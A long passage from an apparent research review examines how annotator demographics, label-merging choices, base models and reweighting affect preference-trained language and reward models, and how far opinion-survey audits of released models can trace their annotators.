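Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment so far, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers, drawn at random from a set of 1,761, on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts all related to gender, and the answers came from an "uncensored" model, one without the usual safety filtering. The model was sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so the answers varied widely.

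Ali and colleagues report that men found these answers 18% less toxic than women did. This figure is a difference in odds. If half of women would rate an answer above some point on the toxicity scale, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. For emotional awareness, the odds of a higher rating were 27% greater among conservatives than liberals, and 44% greater among Black raters than White raters. (The abstract gives the political gap as 27.9%, but that is the figure for sensitivity. The figure for emotional awareness is 27.1%.) German and American raters did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

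The researchers then used DPO to train seven small language models separately on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings for each group being compared. DPO trains on pairs of answers, so they paired higher-rated answers with lower-rated ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as yes or no.

| Groups compared | How their ratings differed | How the trained models differed |
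|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness | Liberal ratings produced a score 0.049 higher on emotional awareness |
| White and Black | Black raters gave higher ratings for emotional awareness | White ratings produced a score 0.046 higher on emotional awareness |
| Female and male | Men gave lower ratings for toxicity | Female ratings produced a score 0.035 lower on toxicity |

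All three differences between the models were statistically significant. A gap of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini judged about five more answers in every hundred to be emotionally aware. That is sizeable compared with the effect of training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings, which raised the score by only 0.083. The gender gap is relatively smaller, since training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

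### Higher ratings, lower-scoring models

Women saw more toxicity in the answers, and the models trained on their ratings were less toxic, as one would expect. The emotional-awareness results seem backwards, because conservative and Black raters found the answers more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness.

Generous scoring changes what a model learns from comparisons when it hides differences between answers, but higher scores alone do not. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about losing a job, and raters see a cold reply, a polite one and a warm one. Strict raters give them 1, 3 and 5 out of 5, while generous raters give them 4, 5 and 5. The generous ratings don't show that the warm reply is better than the polite one, so a model trained on them learns to avoid coldness but not to prefer warmth over politeness.

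The groups may also mean different things by emotional awareness. If GPT-4o-mini scores it more as liberal or White raters would, a model could suit Black raters very well and still get a lower score. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but this shows only that they and GPT-4o-mini applied similar standards. A better test would have Black and White raters score both models without knowing which was which. Without such a test, the results are good evidence that the models differ but weak evidence that either is better at emotional awareness.

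### How secure are the group differences?

Ali and colleagues pooled results across seven models, which guards against the quirks of any one model. But all seven learned from the same raters, so if the raters in one group happened to be unusual, every model trained on that group's ratings would be affected. The sample included 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings for each quality. Agreement within the groups was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, so ratings from a different 138 Black participants might have produced a noticeably different model.

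The groups did not necessarily rate the same answers either. Each person saw only five, and if the researchers drew 690 White participants' ratings at random to match the other group, about two thirds of the answers in one set would be missing from the other. Some of the difference between the models could therefore come from the answers rather than the raters. Splitting the raters into random groups of the same size and training a model on each would show how much two models can differ by chance.

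The effects may not be the same size in ordinary chatbots. Men and women, or liberals and conservatives, are more likely to disagree about gender than about recipes or spreadsheets. All seven models also had their safety restrictions removed, which left more toxicity for training to reduce. And because the researchers used DPO, they measured changes in what the language models write and did not measure reward scores directly.

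### Merging labels can undo recruitment

Ali and colleagues also kept the raters the same and changed how they combined conflicting toxicity ratings.

| What went into training | Change in toxicity from the untrained model |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each answer | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
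| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Two choices of method made more difference than the annotators' gender. Keeping all ratings instead of taking a majority vote lowered toxicity by a further 0.084, more than twice the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Reducing the five-point scale to two categories, with neutral ratings left out, weakened the effect of training by 0.044, slightly more than the gender difference.

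Merging annotators' labels can also change the pool's effective composition. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of the pool and disagrees with everyone else about which of two answers is better. If the developer keeps every label, the minority supplies 20% of them. If three random annotators vote on each pair and the majority decides, the minority's side wins about 10% of the pairs. If the developer keeps only pairs with unanimous votes, the minority's side wins about 1.5% of those that remain. A developer could therefore pay to recruit a diverse pool and then lose most of its diversity by merging the labels.

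But this can't be the whole explanation for Ali and colleagues' results. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring full consensus would have left only about 260 of the 1,761 for training, and its weak result may reflect that lack of data. Majority voting also had little chance to work as intended, because each answer had only about three raters and the researchers broke ties at random. When two raters disagree, or three all choose different points on the scale, this is the same as picking one rater at random. That probably explains why majority voting and random selection gave such similar results.

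Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Yet averaging, which also replaces conflicting ratings with a single number, did almost as well as keeping them all. Both methods give some weight to every rater's opinion of each answer they rated, including how strongly they felt. I think that is the more useful lesson. A larger fall in toxicity does not by itself mean that a model represents its raters better, since a group that tolerates rude jokes might feel better represented by a model that still tells some.

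An older method, introduced in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) for classifying toxic comments, makes the choice of voters explicit. A program learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The user then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and the program repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their ratings and combines them. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they included 2.9 times as many non-White people as the dataset's usual pool would have supplied. The new juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. Changing the jury requires no new labels, but a jury can include only the kinds of people already in the dataset.

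### A different model need not fit its own group better

*Whose Preferences?* (Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model trained on a group's labels predicts that group best. The study, which focused on content moderation, showed 1,000 annotators pairs of similar comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other. People aged 38 and over gave different answers from younger people, and answers also varied with education and politics.

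The researchers then trained separate classifiers on the labels of different groups, repeating this with 20 random splits of the data. A classifier trained on White annotators' labels predicted non-White annotators' labels with 58.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier trained on non-White annotators' own labels was only 55.6% accurate. Men's labels were harder to predict than women's, whichever group's labels were used for training.

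The amount of data may be part of the reason, since there were about 1,600 White annotators and 1,000 non-White ones. If two groups agree about most things, a classifier can learn to predict one group's labels better from a large set of the other group's labels than from a small set of its own. A separate model trained on labels from a few added annotators from a neglected group could therefore serve that group worse than a shared model would.

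The classifiers for different genders, races and ages differed significantly in how accurately they predicted everyone's labels. Agis Lerner and colleagues take this as evidence that the annotators' backgrounds affected the models. This evidence is rather indirect, because fewer or noisier training labels can also make a classifier less accurate. The classifiers also learned people's guesses about what the average American would say rather than their own opinions, because the researchers had to add older data to get enough labels and most of it lacked personal opinions. Two groups could hold different views of fairness and still make the same guess about the average American, or hold the same view and guess differently.

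They also had the classifiers for different groups vote, which gave each group equal weight regardless of how many labels it had supplied. The vote was significantly more accurate than a single classifier trained on all the labels for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly less accurate for none. Giving small groups equal weight may explain some of the improvement. But some of the largest combinations benefited too, and a vote among several classifiers is often more accurate than a single classifier even when the classifiers have nothing to do with demographic groups.

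### Reward models for seven countries

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues come closest to the experiment that matters most here, because they trained explicit reward models on different national pools. They started with two existing reward models, one from OpenAssistant and a newer one called Tülu 3. They trained separate copies of each on PRISM labels from one country at a time (Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel or Canada) and tested each copy on other participants from the same country.

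Ordinary training on a country's labels raised the OpenAssistant model's average accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1%. The gain was largest for Mexico, from 51.6% to 60.9%, while accuracy for South Africa fell from 64.1% to 61.8%. The Tülu 3 model's average accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.6% to 62.9%, possibly because the newer model had already learned most of what it could from these labels.

Training on a national pool changed many of the OpenAssistant model's individual judgements, but the average gain was small because the improvements and new mistakes nearly cancelled out. Oh and colleagues separately tested each copy on the pairs that the original model had got wrong, and the copies got about 27% of these right. Combined with the overall accuracy, this implies that they also got wrong roughly 13% of the pairs that the original had got right.

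These accuracies don't show whether the copies learned national tastes. Every country's labels came from PRISM and concerned the same kind of short replies from the same 21 chatbots, so Canadian labels might have improved accuracy on Mexican participants as much as Mexican labels did. Testing every copy on every country's participants would answer this. If each copy predicted participants from its own country better than the other copies did, national differences would be a good explanation. The test groups would need to be larger, though, because Oh and colleagues set aside only about 15% of participants for testing, or six people in a country with 40 participants.

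Their own method is meant to isolate what is distinctive about each country. It drops most labels that agree with the original reward model and gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict it. At the basic setting, if the original model scores the rejected answer two points higher than the chosen one, the label counts for about a seventh of a full label. Without this weighting, training the OpenAssistant model only on disagreements lowered average accuracy to 46.9%, worse than guessing, because the copies had mostly learned to reverse the original model's rankings. With both steps and some tuning, average accuracy reached 63.4%.

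Oh and colleagues argue that strong disagreements are more likely to be errors, which is reasonable in some cases. But the weighting also gives the least influence to people whose preferences differ most from those of the original annotators, so a country's reward model still partly reflects those annotators' preferences.

Oh and colleagues also compared the reward models' scores with national survey answers in four countries where their method had done well. Agreement rose from about 83% to 92% for Chile, Mexico and Canada, but fell slightly for Australia. The three rises are so similar that they could reflect a change common to all the copies, such as less extreme scores. *Population Fidelity* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that training a model for a country makes it resemble that country's people. German cultural fine-tuning worsened the match with demographic subgroups in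 49.7% of comparisons and improved it in 42.5%. Within Germany, it improved only 18 of 48 comparisons. Cultural fine-tuning need not use annotators' preferences, so this is a warning about the general approach and does not contradict Oh and colleagues' results.

### What simulated pools can and cannot test

Recruiting several large pools is expensive, so some researchers use language models to simulate annotators. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün created 5,000 synthetic "villagers" with ages, incomes, education levels and personalities modelled on American data. Each villager chose between responses to ten everyday problems, and they used all 50,000 choices to train one Llama 3 model with DPO. According to an AI judge, training helped more with financial problems than with social ones, and it helped villagers with more education slightly more than those with less.

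This experiment measures who benefits from a single pooled model. It doesn't vary the pool, though that would be easy with the same villagers. The education effect is also tiny, with a coefficient of 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is statistically significant because there are so many villagers. Generating more would give a more precise estimate of how Llama plays these characters, but wouldn't bring that estimate closer to how real people with the same education would choose. Llama also wrote the responses and judged the results. The main pattern held when the researchers removed or shuffled the profiles given to the judge, and they acknowledge that the synthetic preferences still need checking against human data.

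In the comparisons researchers have made, simulated people differ from real ones in ways that would distort an experiment on annotator pools. When GPT-4o held the conversations in place of the PRISM-X participants, it chose less varied topics and favoured models by their position in the list. Kirk and colleagues found that it ranked the first model listed top 45% of the time and the last one only 7% of the time, while real participants showed little preference for any position. If annotators in every simulated pool share the same habits, different pools will tend to train similar models, and the experiment will understate how much recruitment matters.

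Stereotypes can have the opposite effect. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested 11 language models in two versions, one with only basic training and one trained to follow instructions. Giving a basic version a demographic profile moved its ratings towards those of the real group. With the instruction-trained versions, profiles improved accuracy for majority groups but reduced it for minority groups, mainly in offensiveness ratings. The ratings reflected stereotypes of a group rather than its members' actual views. A simulated pool of Black annotators could therefore train a clearly different model from a simulated White pool because of the simulator's stereotypes.

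Simulation is more useful for testing methods. A researcher who sets each simulated annotator's preferences can check whether a training procedure recovers them, or how much of a minority's influence survives a majority vote. Measuring how much real groups' preferences differ, and how much of that difference reaches a trained model, still requires real annotators.

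## Can the opinions of released models be traced to their annotators?

Researchers can test the effect of an annotator pool directly only by training the same model several times on different people's labels. A released model comes from one training run, often on labels from a pool that its developer has never described. Since 2023, researchers have tried to infer who labelled the data for such models by asking them opinion-survey questions and finding the group of people whose answers are most similar. For example, a model that answers like young graduates may have been trained on labels from young graduates.

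### How an audit works

The most widely copied method comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. The polls include details about each respondent, so the researchers could calculate how 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65, answered each question.

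The researchers show a language model a question with options A, B, C and so on. They record the probability that the model gives each letter as its next word, leave out the option of refusing, and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. They then compare the result with a group's answers:

$$\mathcal{A}(D_m, D_G; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}\big(D_m(q), D_G(q)\big)}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

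Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_m(q)$ is the distribution of the model's answers to question $q$, $D_G(q)$ is the distribution of the group's answers, and $N_q$ is the number of options. WD, the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement along the scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving every answer by one option gives a distance of 1. The largest possible distance is $N_q - 1$, so alignment runs from 0 to 1.

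Suppose the question is whether the town library should open on Sundays.

| | Strongly for | For | Against | Strongly against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Parents | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Students | 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% |

The distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The totals for the model and the parents are 40% and 70% after the first option, 70% and 90% after the second, and 90% and 95% after the third. The gaps add up to 0.55, so the alignment is 1 − 0.55/3 = 0.82. For the students, the gaps add up to 0.35 and the alignment is 0.88. In the audit, the model would therefore score as closer to students than to parents.

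A reward model gives scores instead of probabilities. To audit one, researchers have it score each option as an answer, then give each option a share proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two answers.

### What the early audits found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, including base models and models also tuned with human feedback. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and high-income people. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so tuning on human feedback did not always bring this shift.

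The table gives the alignment of one OpenAI base model and one later tuned model with several groups.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The tuned model fits every one of these groups worse than the base model does, including liberals. It is closest to liberals only because it fits the other groups even worse. The fit is poor partly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, its answers approved of Joe Biden almost without exception, while real liberals are more divided.

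Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the InstructGPT labellers, whom they describe as mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated. This match is weaker than it looks because OpenAI's survey of its labellers did not cover income, politics or religion, so it doesn't show whether they were rich, liberal or secular. Also, only 17% of those who replied were American, while OpinionQA covers only Americans.

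OpenAI's base models matched the opinions of people over 65 poorly before any annotators had shaped them. The tuned models' poor match with that group is therefore weak evidence of annotator influence, even though OpenAI had almost no labellers over 65. In a footnote, Santurkar and colleagues warn that their method can't be said to recover the make-up of OpenAI's annotator pool, because the data and workers behind the company's commercial models were not public.

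Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. They used a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answer options. The Anthropic model they tested gave answers most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

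The people who gave feedback on this model were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census, so the audit again seems to point to the annotators. But Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. If the labels had pulled the model towards North American opinion, more training on them should have increased the resemblance. They report this result only in a footnote, without figures, but it suggests that the resemblance may come from elsewhere, for example from the mostly English text the model was first trained on.

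A model's opinions can be closer to one country's than to any other's and still be far from them. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

### Separating the stages of training

Developers usually train a model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, before they train it on preferences. An audit of the finished model can't separate the effects of the two stages. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared versions of Llama 2 and Mistral models from before and after each stage, where developers had released them.

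The comparison used 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before tuning, Llama 2's answers were 0.3 percentage points more similar to Americans' answers than to Jordanians'. After Meta had turned it into a chatbot, the difference was 4.5 points. Its answers were 2.5 points more similar to Nigerians' than to Americans' before tuning, but 3.5 points more similar to Americans' afterward. The other models tested showed similar trends.

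But only one of the four finished chatbots, Llama 2 Chat, was trained on human preference labels. The other three were trained on GPT-4's judgments of answers. A shift towards American opinion therefore doesn't require American annotators, although GPT-4 itself was trained with human feedback. Meta had not released the intermediate version of Llama 2 Chat, so Ryan and colleagues could not tell which training stage had shifted its opinions.

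They separated the stages more clearly in a test of English dialects. Each model read a transcript of a word-guessing game between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers and had to name the secret word. Accuracy differed between dialects by about 1 percentage point before tuning and by as much as 17.1 points afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29.3 points on American conversations, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. Preference tuning changed accuracy far less. The gap therefore came mostly from the example answers, but someone who tested only the finished models could easily blame the annotators.

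Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model behind Starling, one of the chatbots that had learned from GPT-4's judgements. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score 181 countries as answers. For the 21 countries that Americans had rated in Gallup polls, the reward model's ranking had a correlation of 0.926 with the 2017 ratings.

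Ryan and colleagues did not compare this ranking with opinion in other countries, so although it sounds distinctly American, it may not be. People in many places would also put Canada near the top and North Korea near the bottom. Among all 181 countries, the reward model ranked Morocco first, ahead of the United States, a result that hardly looks like typical American opinion.

The Starling chatbot's ranking of countries stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral and did not come to match its reward model's. Ryan and colleagues think this is because questions about favourite countries rarely came up in training. An audit of a chatbot can therefore miss biases in its reward model.

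### Seven reward models with similar leanings

*Reward Model Perspectives* applies the survey method to seven open reward models, tested in 2024. Their alignment with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for OpenAssistant's larger Pythia model. Alignment varied more between reward models than between demographic groups.

Part of that range may come from the scale of the scores. If a reward model scores three options 1, 0.5 and 0, the conversion gives them shares of 51%, 31% and 19%, which would closely match a group split in about the same way. If another reward model scores them 10, 5 and 0, the first option gets 99%. Both models rank the options identically, but the second appears to match the group very poorly.

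The order of the groups varied less. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two reward models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The reward models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They were also relatively close to people with incomes under $30,000 and relatively far from people with more extreme political views. The rankings correlated strongly for income groups (0.91) but only moderately for education groups (0.42), so the finding about education is less secure.

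This shared order is hard to explain by who labelled the data. Three of the seven models came from OpenAssistant, whose surveyed volunteers were mostly young men. Starling's reward model was trained on GPT-4's judgements. Neither the volunteers nor GPT-4 closely resembles Southerners with little formal education.

*Reward Model Perspectives* treats the shared order as a warning about the language models that developers will train, because reward models that rank answers in the same way should produce the same language model. But the size of the score gaps also affects the result, and reward models can put groups in a similar order while preferring different answers. In the paper's own stereotype test, for example, Beaver never preferred the option that the answer is unknown, while OpenAssistant's smaller Pythia model tended to choose it.

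### Why two audits can point in opposite directions

Two audits used questions from the same dataset. Santurkar and colleagues linked the opinions of OpenAI's tuned models with those of wealthy, educated liberals, while the other audit linked the opinions of reward models with those of poorer and less educated people. The reward models look more like the base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested than the tuned ones.

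In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave US census questions to 43 language models and found that the answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. Many models favoured whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders, the base models spread their answers almost evenly across the options, whatever the question.

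A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will look closest to the most divided group. In the library example, a model that gives each option 25% has an alignment of 0.95 with the students and 0.65 with the parents. It would also score 0.65 with a group that held exactly the reverse of the parents' views. In such cases the audit measures how divided each group is and gives almost no information about the model's opinions.

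Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern with the survey questions behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. People with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics gave the most evenly divided answers among income, political and religious groups. Santurkar and colleagues had found these groups closest to the base models. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched badly, gave the least evenly divided answers in their categories. The same effect could explain why the reward models matched people with low incomes, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested only language models.

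They also suggest that the order of the options could explain the shift towards liberal and educated groups after tuning. This is less certain, because Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and report that their results held.

The two audits also tested different things, since a tuned language model amplifies small differences in reward. Suppose a reward model scores the four answers about Sunday opening 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, from "strongly for" to "strongly against", and we use those scores to tune a language model that starts out equally likely to give each answer, with a penalty weight $\tau$ of 0.1.

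| | Share for each answer, in order | Alignment with students | Alignment with parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 29%, 26%, 24%, 21% | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Tuned language model | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The language model's opinions resemble the parents', even though it was trained on a reward model whose opinions resemble the students'. Audits of reward models and chatbots can therefore give conflicting results even when the underlying preferences are the same.

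### How much depends on the wording

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered surveys consistently. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. An auditor could therefore mistake the effect of a questionnaire's format for a cultural difference.

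Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. When they forced the model to choose between countries, it again showed a ranking. When they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. This shows that the ranking depended on forcing a choice, but it doesn't prove that the model has no leaning, because the neutral answer could be a habit learned in training.

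Prompting a model to answer for a particular country doesn't solve the problem. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models' answers for all countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale, far from the human data. When Durmus and colleagues asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, while about 31% of Russians chose that answer.

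Khan and colleagues say their results do not make such audits fundamentally invalid, and some findings may hold in narrow conditions. They recommend that researchers preregister their method and then try to break their own results. Reward models avoid some difficulties because they can't refuse to answer and don't need to write anything. Still, *Reward Model Perspectives* checked the effect of layout on only one survey question, where the reward models' rankings of the options remained stable.

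### What reward models inherit from their base models

Even a perfectly reliable audit would not show where a model's opinions came from. Apart from the annotators, the main possible source is the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored single words as answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

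The study compared two sets of words that psychologists had already sorted. Words of agency, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while words of communion, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The Llama-based reward models ranked words of agency higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked words of communion higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever.

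An earlier comparison by some of the same researchers included two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based one to variations of "Love". Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the pretrained Llama and Gemma models gave to these words before any preference training.

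They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, then narrowed until it levelled off about a third of the way through. In runs of different lengths, more data produced smaller gaps, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome most of the difference.

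Reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were even more inclined towards communion than those built on Gemma. The gap between them and the Llama and Gemma models had not closed after 100,000 comparisons. Another pair, built on Llama and Gemma by other researchers, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That pair's training method is designed to preserve more of the base model, so the difference may have lasted longer than it usually does.

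These experiments hold the labels fixed and change the base model. They show that two developers could buy the same labels from the same people and still get reward models with different values. An auditor who noticed that one of these models favoured love over freedom might wrongly conclude that its annotators did too.

Training on the same labeled data still drew the two models together. Scores rose for words such as "choice" in the Gemma-based model and for words such as "families" in the Llama-based model. A small pool would probably leave more of the base model's preferences in place. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, for example, the Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings for each quality.

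The figure of 100,000 comes from one pair of values, one-word answers and models with only two or three billion parameters, so it is not a general threshold. Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama and Gemma language models tended to grow with their size, so larger reward models might need more data.

Inherited values help explain why reward models differ, but not why seven of them ranked groups of Americans in a similar order. That similarity more likely comes from something the models share, such as overlapping internet text, or from the tendency of evenly spread answers to match groups whose members disagree.

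### When a model's opinions take shape

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models while training them, instead of testing only the final models. They regularly asked the models 550 questions adapted from PRISM, on topics such as abortion and immigration. The models answered in their own words, which avoids the bias towards particular letters in multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with its classifications 92% of the time.

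Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, gave 15 points more support for immigration. The training examples leaned the same way, with 72% of the relevant WildChat answers neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones supportive.

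The researchers then trained the models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback, which is labeled by AI, and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices. They conclude that this stage changed the models' opinions little or not at all. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for their UltraFeedback results. No stance on abortion moved by more than 13 points, but one training method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

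The changes were probably small because the chosen and rejected answers usually expressed similar opinions and differed mainly in style. Annotators can express a political opinion only if the answers differ on it, so an audit that finds a balanced model doesn't prove that the annotators were balanced.

To see what happens when the answers do disagree, Bhatia and colleagues generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked either all the supporting answers or all the opposing ones as preferred. When DPO trained a Llama model on data that favoured support, the share of answers supporting immigration rose by 53 points. With PPO, which uses a separate reward model, that share changed by 0 points when the data favoured support and fell by 2 points when the data favoured opposition.

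Bhatia and colleagues attribute the PPO result to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. Although the labels were completely one-sided, the finished model barely reflected this. As with Starling's ranking of countries, an audit of the language model alone could miss what its reward model had learned.

People can also influence a model through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors wrote example answers for this step and also compared answers. If OpenAI's models did pick up their contractors' opinions, they may have done so entirely by imitating the examples rather than through the reward model.

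### What an audit can reveal about a pool

Audits are more useful for checking how well a model's answers match a population's views than for identifying its annotators. If a developer says that a chatbot reflects the views of Nigerians, researchers can compare its answers with a survey of Nigerians without knowing who labelled the data. They should vary the order and wording of the options, include free-text answers, and report how well a model that spread its answers evenly across the options would have scored.

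To link a model's opinions to its annotators, researchers would also need to audit the model just before preference training. The change in its opinions during that training is better evidence about the labels than the final score, which includes everything the model had learned earlier. Researchers would also need the annotators' own answers to the audit questions, because age and education are poor substitutes for opinions. Training a copy of the base model on another pool's judgements of the same responses would show whether the change was specific to the original annotators.

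Even then, the audit could not reveal how many people of each kind were in the pool, because a few people who label a lot can produce the same scores as many people who each label less. Distinguishing the two pools would require the developer's records of who labelled what.

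## Can a representative sample or reweighting remove the dependence?

A developer who has recorded who labelled what can correct an unbalanced annotator pool by reweighting, a method from opinion polling. The developer chooses a target population, compares each group's share of the pool with its share of that population, and gives more weight to labels from under-represented groups and less to labels from over-represented ones.

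Reweighting is an inferior substitute for a random sample. A developer who could pick people at random from the whole target population, and persuade all of them to take part, would get roughly the right mix on every trait, including traits nobody recorded. In practice, developers recruit annotators through platforms and contractors, and people can decline.

### What the weights do and what they cost

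Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, set out the calculation for annotators. A person in group $s$ gets the weight

$$w_s = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

where $P_s$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_s$ is its share of the pool.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 people contains 800 members of group G and 200 of group H, and the target population is split evenly between the two groups. Each member of G gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each member of H gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Each group then has a total weight of 500. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, this reweighting would put B first instead of A, if everyone labels the same number of pairs or the developer corrects for the difference.

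The correction makes the result less precise, because it now leans heavily on 200 people. Survey statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = 640$$

If opinions vary as much in one group as in the other, the weighted pool gives estimates about as precise as those from 640 equally weighted people. Precision falls quickly as the pool becomes more lopsided. With only ten members of H among the thousand, each would need a weight of 50, and the estimates would be about as precise as those from 40 people. If the pool had no members of H, weighting could not represent their opinions.

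Weights also can't produce a preference that nobody in the pool comes close to holding. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that reweighting affects the trained model only through the share of labels that each answer gets on each question. That share is an average of individual annotators' tendencies. If every annotator in the pool picks a blunt answer over a tactful one between 20% and 60% of the time, no set of weights can make the blunt answer win 70% of the comparisons. How far a developer can move the share within that range depends on whether the weights can target individual annotators, which is impossible when labels are anonymous.

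Eckman and colleagues tested a form of reweighting in a simulation. They started from 3,000 real tweets that many people had labelled, and invented two equally common types of annotator: a lenient type, less likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive, and a strict type, more likely to do so. Their balanced dataset had six labels per tweet from each type. An unbalanced dataset had only three from the strict type, which they corrected by duplicating those three labels. Classifiers trained on the corrected data estimated what share of people would find a tweet offensive about as well as classifiers trained on the balanced data. Classifiers trained on the uncorrected data gave worse estimates, and their errors grew as the two types moved further apart.

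The classifiers' yes-or-no predictions were about equally accurate whichever dataset they were trained on, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Copying labels helped less with hate speech, where only about one label in six was positive. It didn't improve the estimates across all tweets, though it seemed to help on the tweets people disagreed about most.

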